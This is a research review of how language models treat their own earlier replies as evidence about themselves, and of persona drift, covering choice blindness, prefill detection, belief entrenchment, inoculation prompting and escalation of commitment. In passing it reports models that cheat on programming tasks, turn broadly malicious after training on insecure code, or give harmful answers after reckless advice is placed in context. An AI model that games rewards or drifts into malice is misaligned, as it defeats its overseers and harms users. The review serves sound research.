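A model can draw a false conclusion when it treats an action chosen from its own forecast as evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The model then has to choose without being told where the prize is. Its forecast gives each box a 50% chance, so it picks one at random. In every example it learned from, the chosen box held the prize, so it is now certain of winning, even though its chance is still 50%.

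Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. Unlike the expert's choice, the model's choice doesn't depend on where the prize is, so it carries no information about the prize's location. They propose treating the model's own acts as interventions, which leave its beliefs about hidden causes unchanged. Only the consequences of an act, such as seeing a frog, should change those beliefs.

If an assistant followed that rule in the invented example, the probability of carelessness would stay at 1% however it behaved, and it would keep lapsing in about 20% of turns. Its own words could not change its character, although the user's replies still could. It would also predict documents poorly. A single author usually writes a whole text, so the early sentences of a novel or a forum post help predict the later ones, and pre-training rewards a model for using them.

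Bem's student can learn from his behaviour about an attitude he was only dimly aware of, because the attitude helped to cause the behaviour. A model's reply is a random draw from probabilities that already include everything its weights and context contribute, so the draw reveals nothing further about the weights. A model that treats its reply as evidence about itself keeps the transcript consistent, but it does not learn about itself as the student does.

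Developers may be able to train the habit away. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) shows mathematically that, in a simple case, further training on the correct behaviour removes the delusion, and argues that this can take little extra training once the model has learned the task. Post-training might have a similar effect, which could explain why Wang and Koch found that newer models depend much less on a supposed earlier answer, but nobody has shown that this is the reason.

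### What could push in one direction

Many reports of drift describe a change in one direction. For instance, Lu and colleagues found that models moved furthest from the default Assistant in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI philosophy, and only slightly during coding. If a model's replies follow its own predictions and it weighs them correctly, inferring its character from them can't by itself produce a change in one direction.

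Users are the most obvious source of pressure. Suppose a user's teasing raises the chance of a lapse to 60% whichever character is speaking, but the model treats each lapse as unprovoked. If the model starts with a 50% probability that its character is careless, that probability rises to 58% on average after one turn. It rises only because the model fails to discount the teasing; with full discounting, a provoked lapse would be no evidence of carelessness. A user's messages can also influence the model directly. People talk differently to a therapist than to a programmer, so a model can infer from the messages what kind of speaker should answer.

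The other possibility is that the model weighs the evidence unevenly, since lapses are more noticeable than clean turns. If it gave lapses full weight and clean turns half weight on the logarithmic scale, the average would rise from 50% to about 55% in one turn. Halving the weight of both would make almost no difference.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether models' predictions follow the average-belief rule, known as the martingale property, as data accumulates in the context. They found violations in three experiments and concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Bigelow and colleagues' close fit is compatible with this result, because they tested whether evidence moves a model's answers along a particular curve, which can happen even if the updates don't average out to zero.

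*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) studied how a model's view changes when it reasons at length about an open question. The researchers used forecasts of real events, opinions from an online debating forum, and decisions on whether a conference should accept a scientific paper. A second model rated how strongly the first seemed to hold a view at the start and end of its reasoning. The researchers then fitted a straight line that used the first rating to predict the change between the two. Under the average-belief rule the slope should be zero, because a reasoner who can predict how their mind will change ought to have changed it already.

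The slope was mostly positive, so models tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. With a slope of 0.1, for example, two starting beliefs 50 points apart would end up 55 points apart on average. This pattern, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment, appeared across many models and prompts, and on forecasting questions it was associated with lower accuracy.

This entrenchment would protect the default character of most models, although it seems to supply the biased reading that one-sided drift needs. An assistant that starts out 99% likely to be careful would interpret later events in favour of being careful. Entrenchment would make drift worse only after something else had made carelessness seem more likely, such as a user provoking several lapses. The experiments also measured opinions about the outside world, and a model may weigh evidence about its own character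 differently.

Conversations between two copies of a model make the user's role easier to examine, because no human is involved. Ko and Geiping had pairs of copies debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. Each model's debates ended in a characteristic region on a map of the text's wording and content. They ran a few settings three times, and the endings were similar each time. If the debates had simply spread out, their endings should have been more scattered. However, a debate's closing remarks differ predictably from its opening ones even if neither debater's character has changed.

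Ko and Geiping also cite an Anthropic finding that over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to messages made largely of symbols. One explanation is that each copy replied slightly more warmly than the other had. The average-belief rule allows for this, because it holds only if everything in the context follows the model's forecast. A model that expects the user to be human may treat another copy's effusive message as new evidence of what kind of conversation it is in, even though it would have written much the same message itself.

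### Agents that ask what kind of person they are

Matyas and colleagues built Bem's theory into one of their versions of Gemma 2. Before each action, this agent answered three questions: what kind of person it was, what kind of situation it was in, and what a person like that would do there. The researchers borrowed these questions from a theory of decision-making because Bem had never specified how people draw their inferences. The agent based on Aronson's theory worked like the one based on Festinger's, except that it looked only for conflicts that threatened its view of itself as moral and competent.

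In the simulation of Brehm's product-rating experiment, all three agents raised their rating of the chosen product more after a difficult choice than after an easy one.

| Average change in the chosen product's rating | Difficult choice | Easy choice |
|---|---|---|
| Brehm's participants | +0.86 | +0.47 |
| Festinger agent | +1.18 | +0.15 |
| Aronson agent | +1.55 | +0.29 |
| Bem agent | +1.45 | −0.50 |
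| Gemma 2 without a theory | +0.20 | +0.02 |

Each figure for an agent is an average of 50 simulations. The Bem agent differs from Brehm's participants in one respect. After an easy choice, it rated the chosen product lower than before, whereas they rated it higher. Bem's theory doesn't obviously predict the agent's drop. Choosing a clearly better product is weak evidence of any special liking for it, so the rating should have stayed about the same.

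Matyas and colleagues kept adjusting the agents and their surroundings until the known effects appeared, so the agreement with the human results is weaker evidence than it looks. Because all three theories could be made to produce those effects, the results can't show which one describes people.

In early versions of the peg-turning experiment, the experimenter seemed stressed and asked for help, and the agents treated kindness as reason enough to tell the next participant that the task was fun. The payment then made little difference to their attitudes until the researchers mentioned its size repeatedly. An external justification reduces attitude change only if the agent or person uses it to explain the act, so even a generous payment has little effect when a better explanation is available.

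In another simulated experiment, the researchers told participants they would have to eat a dead earthworm, left them to wait, and then unexpectedly gave them the option of measuring it instead. In the original study, by Ronald Comer and James Laird (1975), 80% still ate the worm. So did 86% of the Bem agents, 78% of the Aronson agents and 60% of the Festinger agents, but none of the agents without a theory. Only 8% of the Bem agents ate it when they could choose from the start. Ten minutes of preparing to eat the worm was apparently enough to change the Bem agents' view of what kind of person they were.

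Plain Gemma 2 seems to have changed its attitude in the peg task, although Matyas and colleagues report that it showed no attitude change anywhere. On a scale from −5 to +5, it rated the task at 1.15 after agreeing to praise it for $5 and 1.33 after agreeing for $200, compared with 0.40 when the experimenter had only asked it to describe the task. Agreeing raised the rating by far more than chance would explain. But the rating was no lower for $200 than for $5, even though the larger payment should have made the praise weaker evidence of enjoyment. A model that takes on the slant of the preceding text would produce this pattern, and so would one that infers a character from its behaviour but ignores the reasons for it.

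## Whether the model treats earlier turns as its own acts

Dissonance theory and self-perception theory both concern things people believe they have done. A stranger's essay may persuade you, but you have no need to justify writing it, and it isn't evidence of your own opinions. The three views of a model's shift therefore lead to different predictions when the same words in a conversation are attributed to different speakers.

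| Apparent source of the words | Pull towards consistency | Text conditioned on text | Inference about the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, freely | Strong influence | Some influence | Strong influence |
| The model, under orders | Weaker | No change | Weaker, if any speaker would have obeyed |
| Another model | Only as advice | No change | Weak, unless the two seem alike |
| The user | Only as advice | No change | Weak, and mostly evidence about the user |

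The middle column describes the crudest version of the conditioning view. A more careful version takes speaker labels into account. People in written dialogues repeat their own opinions more often than other people's, so a model trained to predict dialogue should learn to use the labels. But this version makes almost the same predictions as the inference view, so in practice experiments on authorship can rule out only the crude version.

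### People who defend choices they never made

People can give reasons for a choice they did not make if they believe it was theirs, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed this in 2005 with pairs of photographs of women's faces. Participants pointed to the face they found more attractive, and the experimenter handed them the photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On some trials he used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected. Participants noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time, according to *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026). When they missed a swap, they explained the choice as if it were their own, sometimes by pointing to features that only the rejected face had.

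Wu repeated the experiment with 50 people who compared pairs of chatbot replies. They failed to notice 91% of the 200 times their chosen reply was swapped for the rejected one. One participant chose a reply that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to Venus. When the next page showed the rejected reply, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

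Choice blindness also affects political opinions, though the rates vary. During a Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, secretly altered people's survey answers to place them in the opposite political camp. Participants noticed at most 22% of the altered answers, and 92% accepted the altered overall score. In a 2018 study by Thomas Strandberg and colleagues, participants corrected about half of the altered answers. Their opinions moved towards the false answers they had accepted, and the shift was still there a week later. The shift was larger when people had argued for the false answer, which fits Janis and King's idea of self-persuasion, but it also occurred when they had only confirmed it.

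Memory may also change. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, people who had missed a swap later misremembered 68% of the swapped answers in the direction of the swap, but changed only 19% of the untouched answers. However, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues found no change in voting intentions in Argentina in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017). Their participants were less confident about the altered answers, even when they had not noticed the alteration.

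Bem's theory explains these results more easily than Festinger's. Someone who accepts a false answer as their own shows little sign of inner conflict, but they have new evidence about what they think. *Depolarizing American voters*, which reports a similar experiment in the United States, similarly explains the shift as people interpreting their own survey responses. The human results also make it less strange that GPT-4o, in Wang and Koch's experiment, adopted an answer that a sentence falsely described as its own.

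### Telling a model that it chose the other answer

Wu also tried the swap on fifteen models. Each model compared two replies and explained its choice. The user then said something like "Great, so you preferred Response A" when the model had chosen B. Nine models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4.1% to 33.0%.

Models have an advantage over people here, because their earlier answer is still in the context. Wu tried to reduce this advantage by having the model first give only its choice, without reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of the false claim then rose from 1.5% to 51.7% of trials. But acceptance rose significantly in only four of the fifteen models, and six still detected nearly every false claim.

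Models that can recall an earlier choice may not treat it as binding. When the user described the choice correctly but pressed the model to change it, the typical model did so in 91.4% of trials. A person who had committed to a choice, in the sense psychologists use, would have resisted more.

### A first answer, shown or hidden

A more precise test keeps the model's first answer the same and changes only whether the model can see it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They mainly used Google's Gemma 3 12B and asked it which of two latitudes belonged to a given city.

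In the second round, the transcript showed either Gemma's first answer or "xx" in its place. The prompt also included advice that the researchers had made up and attributed to another model. The adviser agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or had its own answer masked, and the prompt stated the adviser's accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. Gemma then gave a final answer. The researchers ran 2,000 questions through all 36 combinations. In another version, they told Gemma that the first answer came from a different model of similar size.

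| Share of first answers that Gemma changed | First answer shown | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds of advice | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| Opposing advice only | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| First answer credited to another model | 33.2% | 31.3% |

Gemma was much more likely to stick to an answer when it was visible than when it was hidden, but only if the answer was presented as its own. The crude conditioning view cannot explain this, because the visible answer was in the context whether it was attributed to Gemma or to another model. GPT-4o and o1-preview also changed their answers less when the answers were visible, but the test that attributed the answer to another model used Gemma.

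Copying does not explain the result either. Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma a very easy task, picking the even number out of two, and replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed this planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own answers. This resembles Bem's point that people give little weight to what they said before when their inner cues are strong, as when they can plainly see the truth.

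Kumaran and colleagues attribute the effect to a drive for self-consistency. They also suggest that the visible answer may stand in for the evidence that produced it, which is closer to Bem's self-perception theory. If so, Gemma weighs evidence badly. Seeing its first answer raised its confidence by about 21 percentage points, even though that answer came from its own knowledge of the city and rereading it should add nothing. Agreement from an independent model would be new evidence, but it did not make Gemma more likely to keep the answer.

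The result makes more sense if Gemma is predicting what the speaker will say next rather than estimating the latitude. Someone who just said "b" will probably say "b" again, whatever another model's advice. A drive for consistency would produce the same result, so the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations. Any such drive has limits, though, because opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence about twice as far as Bayes' rule allows, even when Gemma could see its own answer.

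### When a model disowns its words

Researchers can also write a reply in the model's place and test whether the model treats it as its own. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gave Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. He then forced the answer to be a random word, such as "bread", and asked whether the model had meant to say it or had said it by accident. The models usually answered that it was an accident.

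To find out how the models could tell, Lindsey identified the pattern of internal activity that goes with the concept of bread and added it while Claude Opus 4.1 was reading the original sentence, before the forced word. The model was then more likely to say that it had meant "bread", and it made up a reason why the word had come to mind. Adding the pattern for an unrelated word did not have the same effect, and neither did adding the bread pattern after the forced word.

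So the model seems to compare the word in the transcript with what it was already disposed to say. When Lindsey gave it false internal evidence that it had intended the word, it accepted the word and explained it, much as people explain a choice after experimenters swap it for another. But Lindsey left the record of the act alone, whereas the Swedish and American experiments falsified it.

A model can easily disown a random word. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used more plausible insertions in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They collected everyday questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters, and kept those that a model answered the same way across seven wordings. Then they inserted text arguing for the other option. In one version, the inserted text was a complete earlier reply, and the user then asked for a final answer.

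When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 directly whether any of its text had been inserted, it recognised 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on their form, and never disowned text it had written. Whether it disowned a reply did not always match whether it followed that reply. In the version with a complete earlier reply, the model went back to its own preference in 28% of trials while still claiming that all the text was its own. In another 4%, it disowned the reply but still followed it.

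Disowning the insertion and rejecting its position also depended on different features of the text. When another model rewrote the insertion in its own style, Claude models were much more likely to disown it, but no more likely to reject its position. In all eight models, rejection depended on whether the insertion went against the model's usual preference. This fits poorly with the consistency view. If a reply binds the model because it is the model's own act, a reply the model disowns should no longer bind it. However, the researchers asked about authorship only after the final answer, and a model's report may not match what it relied on when answering.

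Other factors can also influence these reports. Gemini models and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a coding transcript as their own if the code had worked. When the researchers only asked models to continue a conversation with a replaced turn, almost none mentioned the replacement.

The model had a stable preference on all of these questions. Where it has none, an earlier choice can determine its later preference. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) let random sampling decide a model's choice in a game and then left that choice in the conversation. The model's later preference matched the choice in about 99% of continuations, and its explanations justified the choice even though it had been random. Bem would expect this difference between strong and weak inner cues, but so would anyone predicting the next line of a transcript.

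### What marks a turn as the model's own

*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of a message's role label by placing identical text in an Assistant, a User or a System message (the developer's instructions). In 13 of 25 models with public weights, internal activity for the Assistant version was clearly different from that for the other two. Seven of these 13 could also identify which messages were theirs, while none of the other 12 models could. For example, Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" with probability 0.77 when the text was in an Assistant message, and at most 0.07 otherwise.

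The researchers then edited the internal mark in six of the models. When they gave an Assistant message the mark of a User message, the models stopped claiming it as their own. The opposite edit made the models claim a User message as their own, although the effect was small in some of them. The edits also changed how some models played a guessing game in which the right move depended on who had written a message, even though nobody asked them about authorship.

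This is good evidence that many models keep track of which turns are whose, but the mark appears on any text labelled as the model's, even if the model didn't write it. Li and colleagues call the mark part of a "functional self", which is a grand term for something that the word "Assistant" in a message header can trigger. The results suggest that the crude conditioning view may be about right for some models and wrong for others, since nearly half of the 25 showed no special mark.

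Models may recognise their own writing even when it isn't labelled as theirs. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had Llama-3.1-70B read its own replies and those of four other models to the same 20 prompts. They measured how certain its predictions were by how widely it spread its probabilities over the possible next words. Its predictions were most certain on its own text, even when that text appeared as a user's message. The same model without post-training showed no such difference, and neither did very small models.

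Part of the explanation is that a model assigns high probability to most of its own words, and high-probability text makes its next predictions more certain. This effect doesn't require the model to have a concept of self. It matters for experiments on drift because many of them plant replies that the model did not write. A model's predictions may be less certain after a planted reply than after one of its own, so these experiments may give inaccurate estimates of how strongly a model's own replies influence later ones.

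It is less settled whether a model can recognize its own text. *Know Thyself?* (2025) refers in its subtitle to the "incapability" of AI self-recognition. Its test used text from ten models, so a model that always denied authorship would be right 90% of the time. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), by contrast, reports a model that claimed its own text with a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88 and almost never claimed text by people. When the model played different characters, it was most likely to claim text written in the character it was playing. This fits the inference view well, because the model's claims of authorship then depend on the character it is playing and not only on which model wrote the text.

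Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models often rate an action as safer or more correct when it appears in their own earlier turn than when it appears in a user's message, but that simply telling them they wrote it has little effect.

### An excuse given in training

The human theories also require that nothing else explains the act. In the Stanford experiment, a payment of twenty dollars did explain it, and opinions changed less. The closest parallel in language models is inoculation prompting. Developers ask for a bad behaviour during training and drop the request afterwards, so that the behaviour doesn't become part of the model's general character.

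In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a model on insecure code with an instruction that called it "a malicious, evil assistant". When the instruction was removed after training, the model showed none of the general malice that such training can cause. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) reported a related result for a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the wider misbehaviour, although it still cheated.

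A companion paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), shows that the method can separate two traits. The researchers trained a model to give replies that were both playful and brief. When they asked for brevity in the training prompts, the model became almost as playful as it would have without that request, but hardly any briefer.

This looks like Bem's discounting, but it has a more mechanical explanation. Training changes the weights to make the desired reply more probable. If the instruction already makes an evil reply probable, training has less to change. In the companion paper, how much of a trait remained after training could be predicted from how strongly the instruction had brought it out beforehand. This process doesn't require the model to infer why it acted as it did. In both explanations, though, an act has little effect when the circumstances already made it likely.

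In one case, the model was instructed to show more of a trait than the training replies contained, and training then reduced the trait. Bem's observer would reason in the same way about a student who was paid twenty dollars to praise the peg task but praised it only faintly, and would conclude that he hated the task.

The excuse also does not remove the behaviour. Tan and colleagues could bring the malice back with the instruction "You are evil", and to some extent even with "You write secure code". The model had learned the trait but tied it to certain circumstances. As far as anyone knows, later offers of money did not make the twenty-dollar students praise the spool task again.

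More importantly, all of this concerns changes to the weights, so it cannot show that a model excuses its earlier replies within a conversation.

### Excuses within a conversation

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment inside a conversation, in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*. They took eight pieces of reckless advice, about money or extreme sports, and varied only how the advice appeared in the context. They then asked the model 64 other questions, most of them on unrelated topics, and counted harmful or malicious answers. About 30% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers were harmful or malicious when the advice appeared as examples of an assistant's replies, with a space for the next one, compared with fewer than 1% when the same advice appeared as documents.

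That looks like an effect of authorship, but the examples also invited the model to continue a pattern. Liu and colleagues separated the two effects by putting the advice in real earlier assistant turns, or in the output of a tool the assistant had called. Without any instruction to continue, at most 4.8% of answers were bad in either case, so eight reckless replies of its own were not enough to make the model reckless.

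An instruction to keep up the same style and attitude changed this. It raised Gemini's share of bad answers by about 45 percentage points, whether the advice came from the assistant or from the tool. Grok 4.1 gave bad answers to 35.2% of questions after its own financial advice and 19.0% after its own sports advice, but to fewer than 2% after the tool's advice. So Grok's answers depended on whether the advice was its own, as the consistency and inference views predict, while Gemini's did not. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no difference between examples and documents to begin with.

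In the human theories, an order should weaken the effect of an act because it explains what the person has already done. Liu and colleagues' instruction asked the models for more of the same, so it only appears to conflict with those theories. The models that followed the instruction were obeying it, and Liu and colleagues accept that ordinary instruction-following could explain the result.

A real test of the excuse would keep the same reckless replies in the assistant's turns and change only the user's earlier messages. The user would ask for terrible advice for a comedy sketch in one version and for sincere advice in the other, then move on to something unrelated. If the model treats the replies as its own free acts, or as evidence of its character, the recklessness should spread less to later answers after the sketch request. The best evidence so far comes from GPT-4o's essays about Putin,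 where ordering the model to write the essay removed only about a quarter of the shift. Reckless advice would be a poor choice for this test, though, because it hardly spread without an instruction to continue, so an excuse would have almost nothing to reduce.

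## Whether an earlier answer pulls the next one toward it or away

If a model tries to be consistent, its earlier answers should pull later ones toward them. In people, an earlier act can also have the opposite effect, as when someone behaves worse after a good deed. When researchers ask a model about the same thing twice, the pull toward the earlier answer is often strong. For instance, *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* reports that a model whose context stated its secret choice in a game named that choice with a probability of about 99.9%. But a model can be consistent in such a test just by repeating its answer, so a stricter test asks a different question the second time.

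### Is chess a sport?

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, ran this test on 22 models with public weights, the largest about 150 times the size of the smallest. The test used six yes-or-no questions about each of 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups. For chess, the questions were whether it is a sport, a game, an art form, physically demanding, dangerous or mainly a hobby. Armstrong paired each question with each of the other five in both orders, for 30 pairs per item and 3,600 in all.

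The instructions told the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking a short opinion survey. Armstrong wrote "Yes" or "No" into the model's turn as its answer to one question, then measured how likely it was to answer yes to the next. The two versions of a conversation differed only in that one word, so any difference in the later answer must come from it. Armstrong calls this difference the coupling of the two questions:

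coupling = log odds of "yes" after an earlier "yes" − log odds of "yes" after an earlier "no"

Suppose a model calls chess physically demanding with probability 30% if it has just called chess a sport, and 10% if it has just denied that (these numbers are invented). The odds are 30 to 70 and 10 to 90, and their natural logarithms are −0.85 and −2.20. The coupling is the difference, +1.35, so the odds of a yes are almost four times as high after a yes as after a no. If the next question is whether chess is mainly a hobby, the probabilities might be 40% after a yes and 60% after a no, for a coupling of −0.81. A consistent model could produce this negative value, because someone who thinks chess is a sport has less reason to call it mainly a hobby.

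Most pairs had a positive coupling in all three models without post-training, but in only four of the 19 post-trained models. On average, the earlier answer changed the probability of a later yes by 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in the tiny Qwen3-0.6B. A user would not notice many of the shifts, because the post-trained models were already at least 99% sure of the later answer in about two thirds of the pairs. A change of 1.35 in the log odds would only lower 99% to 96%.

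### One internal direction, used in different ways

At each word, a model's internal activity is a long list of numbers. Armstrong recorded this list at the planted "Yes" and at the planted "No" and subtracted one from the other. The difference, called the question's "commitment direction", shows how the activity changes with the answer. Pairs of questions with more similar commitment directions tended to have higher coupling, with rank correlations between 0.43 and 0.85 depending on the model. Similar wording explained some of this, but correlations of 0.27 to 0.68 remained after Armstrong adjusted for it.

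The marks also shared a large component across chess, tomatoes and politicians, so Armstrong averaged them into a single direction for each model. To test whether this direction carried the earlier answer, Armstrong fixed the model's activity along it at an average value, so it was the same for a yes and a no. This left at most 17% of the coupling in any model, while fixing a random direction left at least 75%.

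Armstrong then shifted the activity along the shared direction by a fixed amount, as an earlier yes would, and measured the effect on the next answer. The shift made a yes more likely for some questions and less likely for others. This effect predicted the coupling in 19 of the 20 models tested, while the size of the change in activity left by the earlier question hardly mattered. The sign of the coupling therefore depends mainly on how the model uses the stored answer when it responds to the later question. Post-training changed that in all three model families where Armstrong could compare models with and without it.

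| Model | Pairs with positive coupling | Questions where the push made "yes" less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, no post-training | 93% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B, post-trained | 48% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no post-training | 63% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, post-trained | 44% | 43% |
| Qwen3 4B, no post-training | 74% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B, post-trained | 52% | 14% |
| Qwen3 4B, later release (Instruct-2507) | 12% | 96% |

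The share of the effect that ten attention heads can reproduce also depends on the model's size. Attention heads are the components that bring information from earlier words to later ones. Ten of them reproduced the whole effect in the smallest post-trained models, but only 28% to 40% of it in models with 70 billion weights or more.

The instructions can reverse the effect. When they described a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent, the share of positive pairs in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 rose from 12% to 81%. The ten heads that had produced the effect under the survey instructions now worked against it. This model may be unusual, since in the five others Armstrong checked, the effect relied on much the same heads under both sets of instructions.

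The name "commitment" overstates how specific the direction is. In two of the Qwen3 models, even a gentler version of the edit reversed more than a third of the answers to questions asked on their own, with no earlier answer to commit to. In those models, the direction seems to carry part of a general tendency to say yes or no. In 16 of the 19 post-trained models, though, at least 90% of such answers stayed the same.

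### Meaning alone does not fix the sign

A model that kept its answers consistent in meaning would have both positive and negative couplings, because some pairs of questions tend to have the same answer and others opposite answers. A share of positive couplings near 50%, as in several of the post-trained models, could therefore reflect consistency, but a share near 0% or 100% could not. Qwen3-0.6B had a positive coupling for every pair, so calling a peanut a nut made the model more likely to call the peanut a fruit and a vegetable too.

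Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 erred in the other direction under the survey instructions. Five of the questions about social groups ask whether most members of a group are honest, trustworthy, competent, respected and concerned for the public good. A yes to one of these should make a yes to the others more likely, and pairs among these five make up about a sixth of all pairs. Only 12% of this model's pairs were positive, so its answers must sometimes have moved away from compatible earlier ones.

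The effect of an earlier answer changed sign between models and between instructions, even though the question pairs and their meanings stayed the same. A general drive for consistency would not produce that. The simplest conditioning view, in which a word makes its own repetition more likely, describes Qwen3-0.6B well but the later Qwen3 4B release badly. The inference view can allow for the change of instructions, because a survey respondent and an assistant are different speakers, but it doesn't obviously explain why a yes from an ordinary adult should make so many compatible answers less likely. The closest human parallel is probably the question-order effect in opinion surveys, where an earlier question can move the next answer toward it or away from it.

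Armstrong inserted every earlier answer into the conversation, and a model might respond differently to an answer it had generated itself. Armstrong also didn't test answers given by the user or another model, so some of the coupling may not depend on the answer being the model's own. The conversations were two-question surveys, too short to show drift. It would help to have people judge which answers fit together, and then count how often each model's answers shift in the direction those people expect.

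### Staying with a failing decision

In Armstrong's survey, the models' answers had no bad consequences. In Barry Staw's 1976 experiment on escalation of commitment, business students gave more money to a failing division if they had chosen it themselves. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, repeated the experiment with OpenAI's o4-mini, which had to split a further $20 million between two divisions.

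| Average given to the division funded before ($ million) | Own earlier choice | Predecessor's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Staw's students, after bad results | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| o4-mini, after bad results | 4.65 | 5.18 |
| o4-mini, after good results | 14.41 | 14.19 |

The model cut funding after bad results regardless of who had made the choice, and it cut slightly more when the choice had been its own. This is the reverse of the human pattern, but the reversal is small and may be due to a difference in the prompts. Only the prompt for the model's own choice included statements that senior managers were watching closely and that the model's job depended on sound judgement, which may have made it more careful with a failing division.

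In another of the experiments, two copies of the model discussed the decision before making it. Barkett and colleagues report that the copies escalated in 99.2% of trials when they were equals and in 46.2% when one was only an adviser. However, the paper's averages for how the money was divided can't all be right. It gives one division's share as 99% among equals, 46% with an adviser and 49% overall, but the two groups were almost the same size, so the overall figure should be about midway between the other two. The experiment needs to be repeated before anyone relies on the escalation figures.

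The model also gave 69% of a $50 million budget to a failing division when the prompt cast it as a finance executive who had championed that division for over twenty years. The executive's stock options depended on the division, and he was going through a divorce and paying for a child's college tuition. The model had made no earlier decision of its own, and the stock options gave the executive a financial reason to fund the division. So although the result superficially resembles human escalation, it is better evidence that a model can play a person who escalates than that its own earlier choices influence its later ones.

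Related experiments study sunk costs, meaning money or effort already spent that cannot be recovered. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights. Earlier spending raises the share of people who continue a failing project by about 35 percentage points, but in the model the difference never exceeded 1.9 points. Naming the effect in the prompt did not produce it either, whereas naming Solomon Asch's conformity experiment raised the model's agreement with an obviously wrong majority from 0% to 83%. Textbook knowledge can therefore produce some human effects in this model, but apparently not the sunk-cost effect. However, the sunk-cost prompts stated outright that abandoning the project was more cost-effective, which made the right answer easy.

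A study that only counts decisions can also miss a weak pull. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a decision model called Jev on a classic sunk-cost problem. Jev refused to invest every time in 2,000 responses, but earlier spending raised the probability it gave to investing from 1% to between 6% and 7%.

Models sometimes persist with a failed approach when nobody tells them plainly that it has failed. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) gave models a planted record of ten earlier steps, which either led to a dead end or were neutral, and then had them search a small collection of documents. Claude Opus 5 switched to a productive line of search 15 percentage points less often after the dead end than after the neutral record. The drop was 5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 63.5 for Qwen3-Next, while MiniMax M2.5 showed no drop.

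Xiao and Yu detected no difference between describing the earlier steps as the model's own work and describing them as someone else's. Staw's students escalated more when they were responsible, so the models seem to be continuing an established pattern more than justifying themselves. But the record had the same format in both cases, and the models may have treated the steps as their own regardless of the description.

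In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), the history came from the model's own choices. Players collect animals in nets, and people tend to keep filling the current net long after another has become the better option. GPT-5 showed this bias more strongly than people and so filled fewer nets. Of these experiments, this one produced the result closest to human persistence. Unlike in Staw's task, the player makes many small choices and is never told that the plan has failed. That may be why persistence appears here and not in o4-mini's investments, but the models also differ, so we can't determine the reason from this comparison.

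### When someone challenges the answer

A person who has publicly taken a position may defend it against criticism and even hold it more strongly afterwards, which researchers call a backfire effect. Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, looked for this effect in GPT-4o, Grok-3, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.5-9B. The models rated their agreement with 12 health claims on a seven-point scale. Four were plainly false, four exaggerated a real effect, and four were reasonable but too absolute. Each model then wrote a claim that contradicted its rating.

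In the next stage, the researchers presented this counter-claim as coming from one of four sources, from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization. They also attached one of four kinds of evidence, from a pilot study of 24 people to a large replicated trial. The model saw its earlier rating and reasoning alongside the new information and rated the original claim again. Qi and Lerman scored each change as

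(steps moved towards the counter-claim) / (source level × evidence level)

with both levels running from 1 to 4. A positive score means persuasion and a negative one means backfire.

The models barely moved on the plainly false claims and generally gave way on the others. Of the 48 averages, one for each pairing of model and claim, only five were negative, and none was below −0.16. The size of the scores is harder to interpret, because the formula scores the same shift higher when the argument is weaker. A two-step shift scores 2 after a Reddit user's pilot study, but only 0.125 after a large World Health Organization trial.

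Qi and Lerman describe their subject as resolving cognitive dissonance, but the results look more like ordinary persuasion, which models resist when they have good reason to be sure. Festinger's theory allows people to reduce dissonance by changing their minds, so the models' giving way does not contradict it. But it does count against commitment in the psychologists' sense, because stating and explaining a position did not make the models hold to it moments later. The experiment can't show whether the earlier rating slowed the change, because every trial included it. Kumaran and colleagues hid the earlier answer in half of their trials and found that seeing it slowed the change in Gemma.

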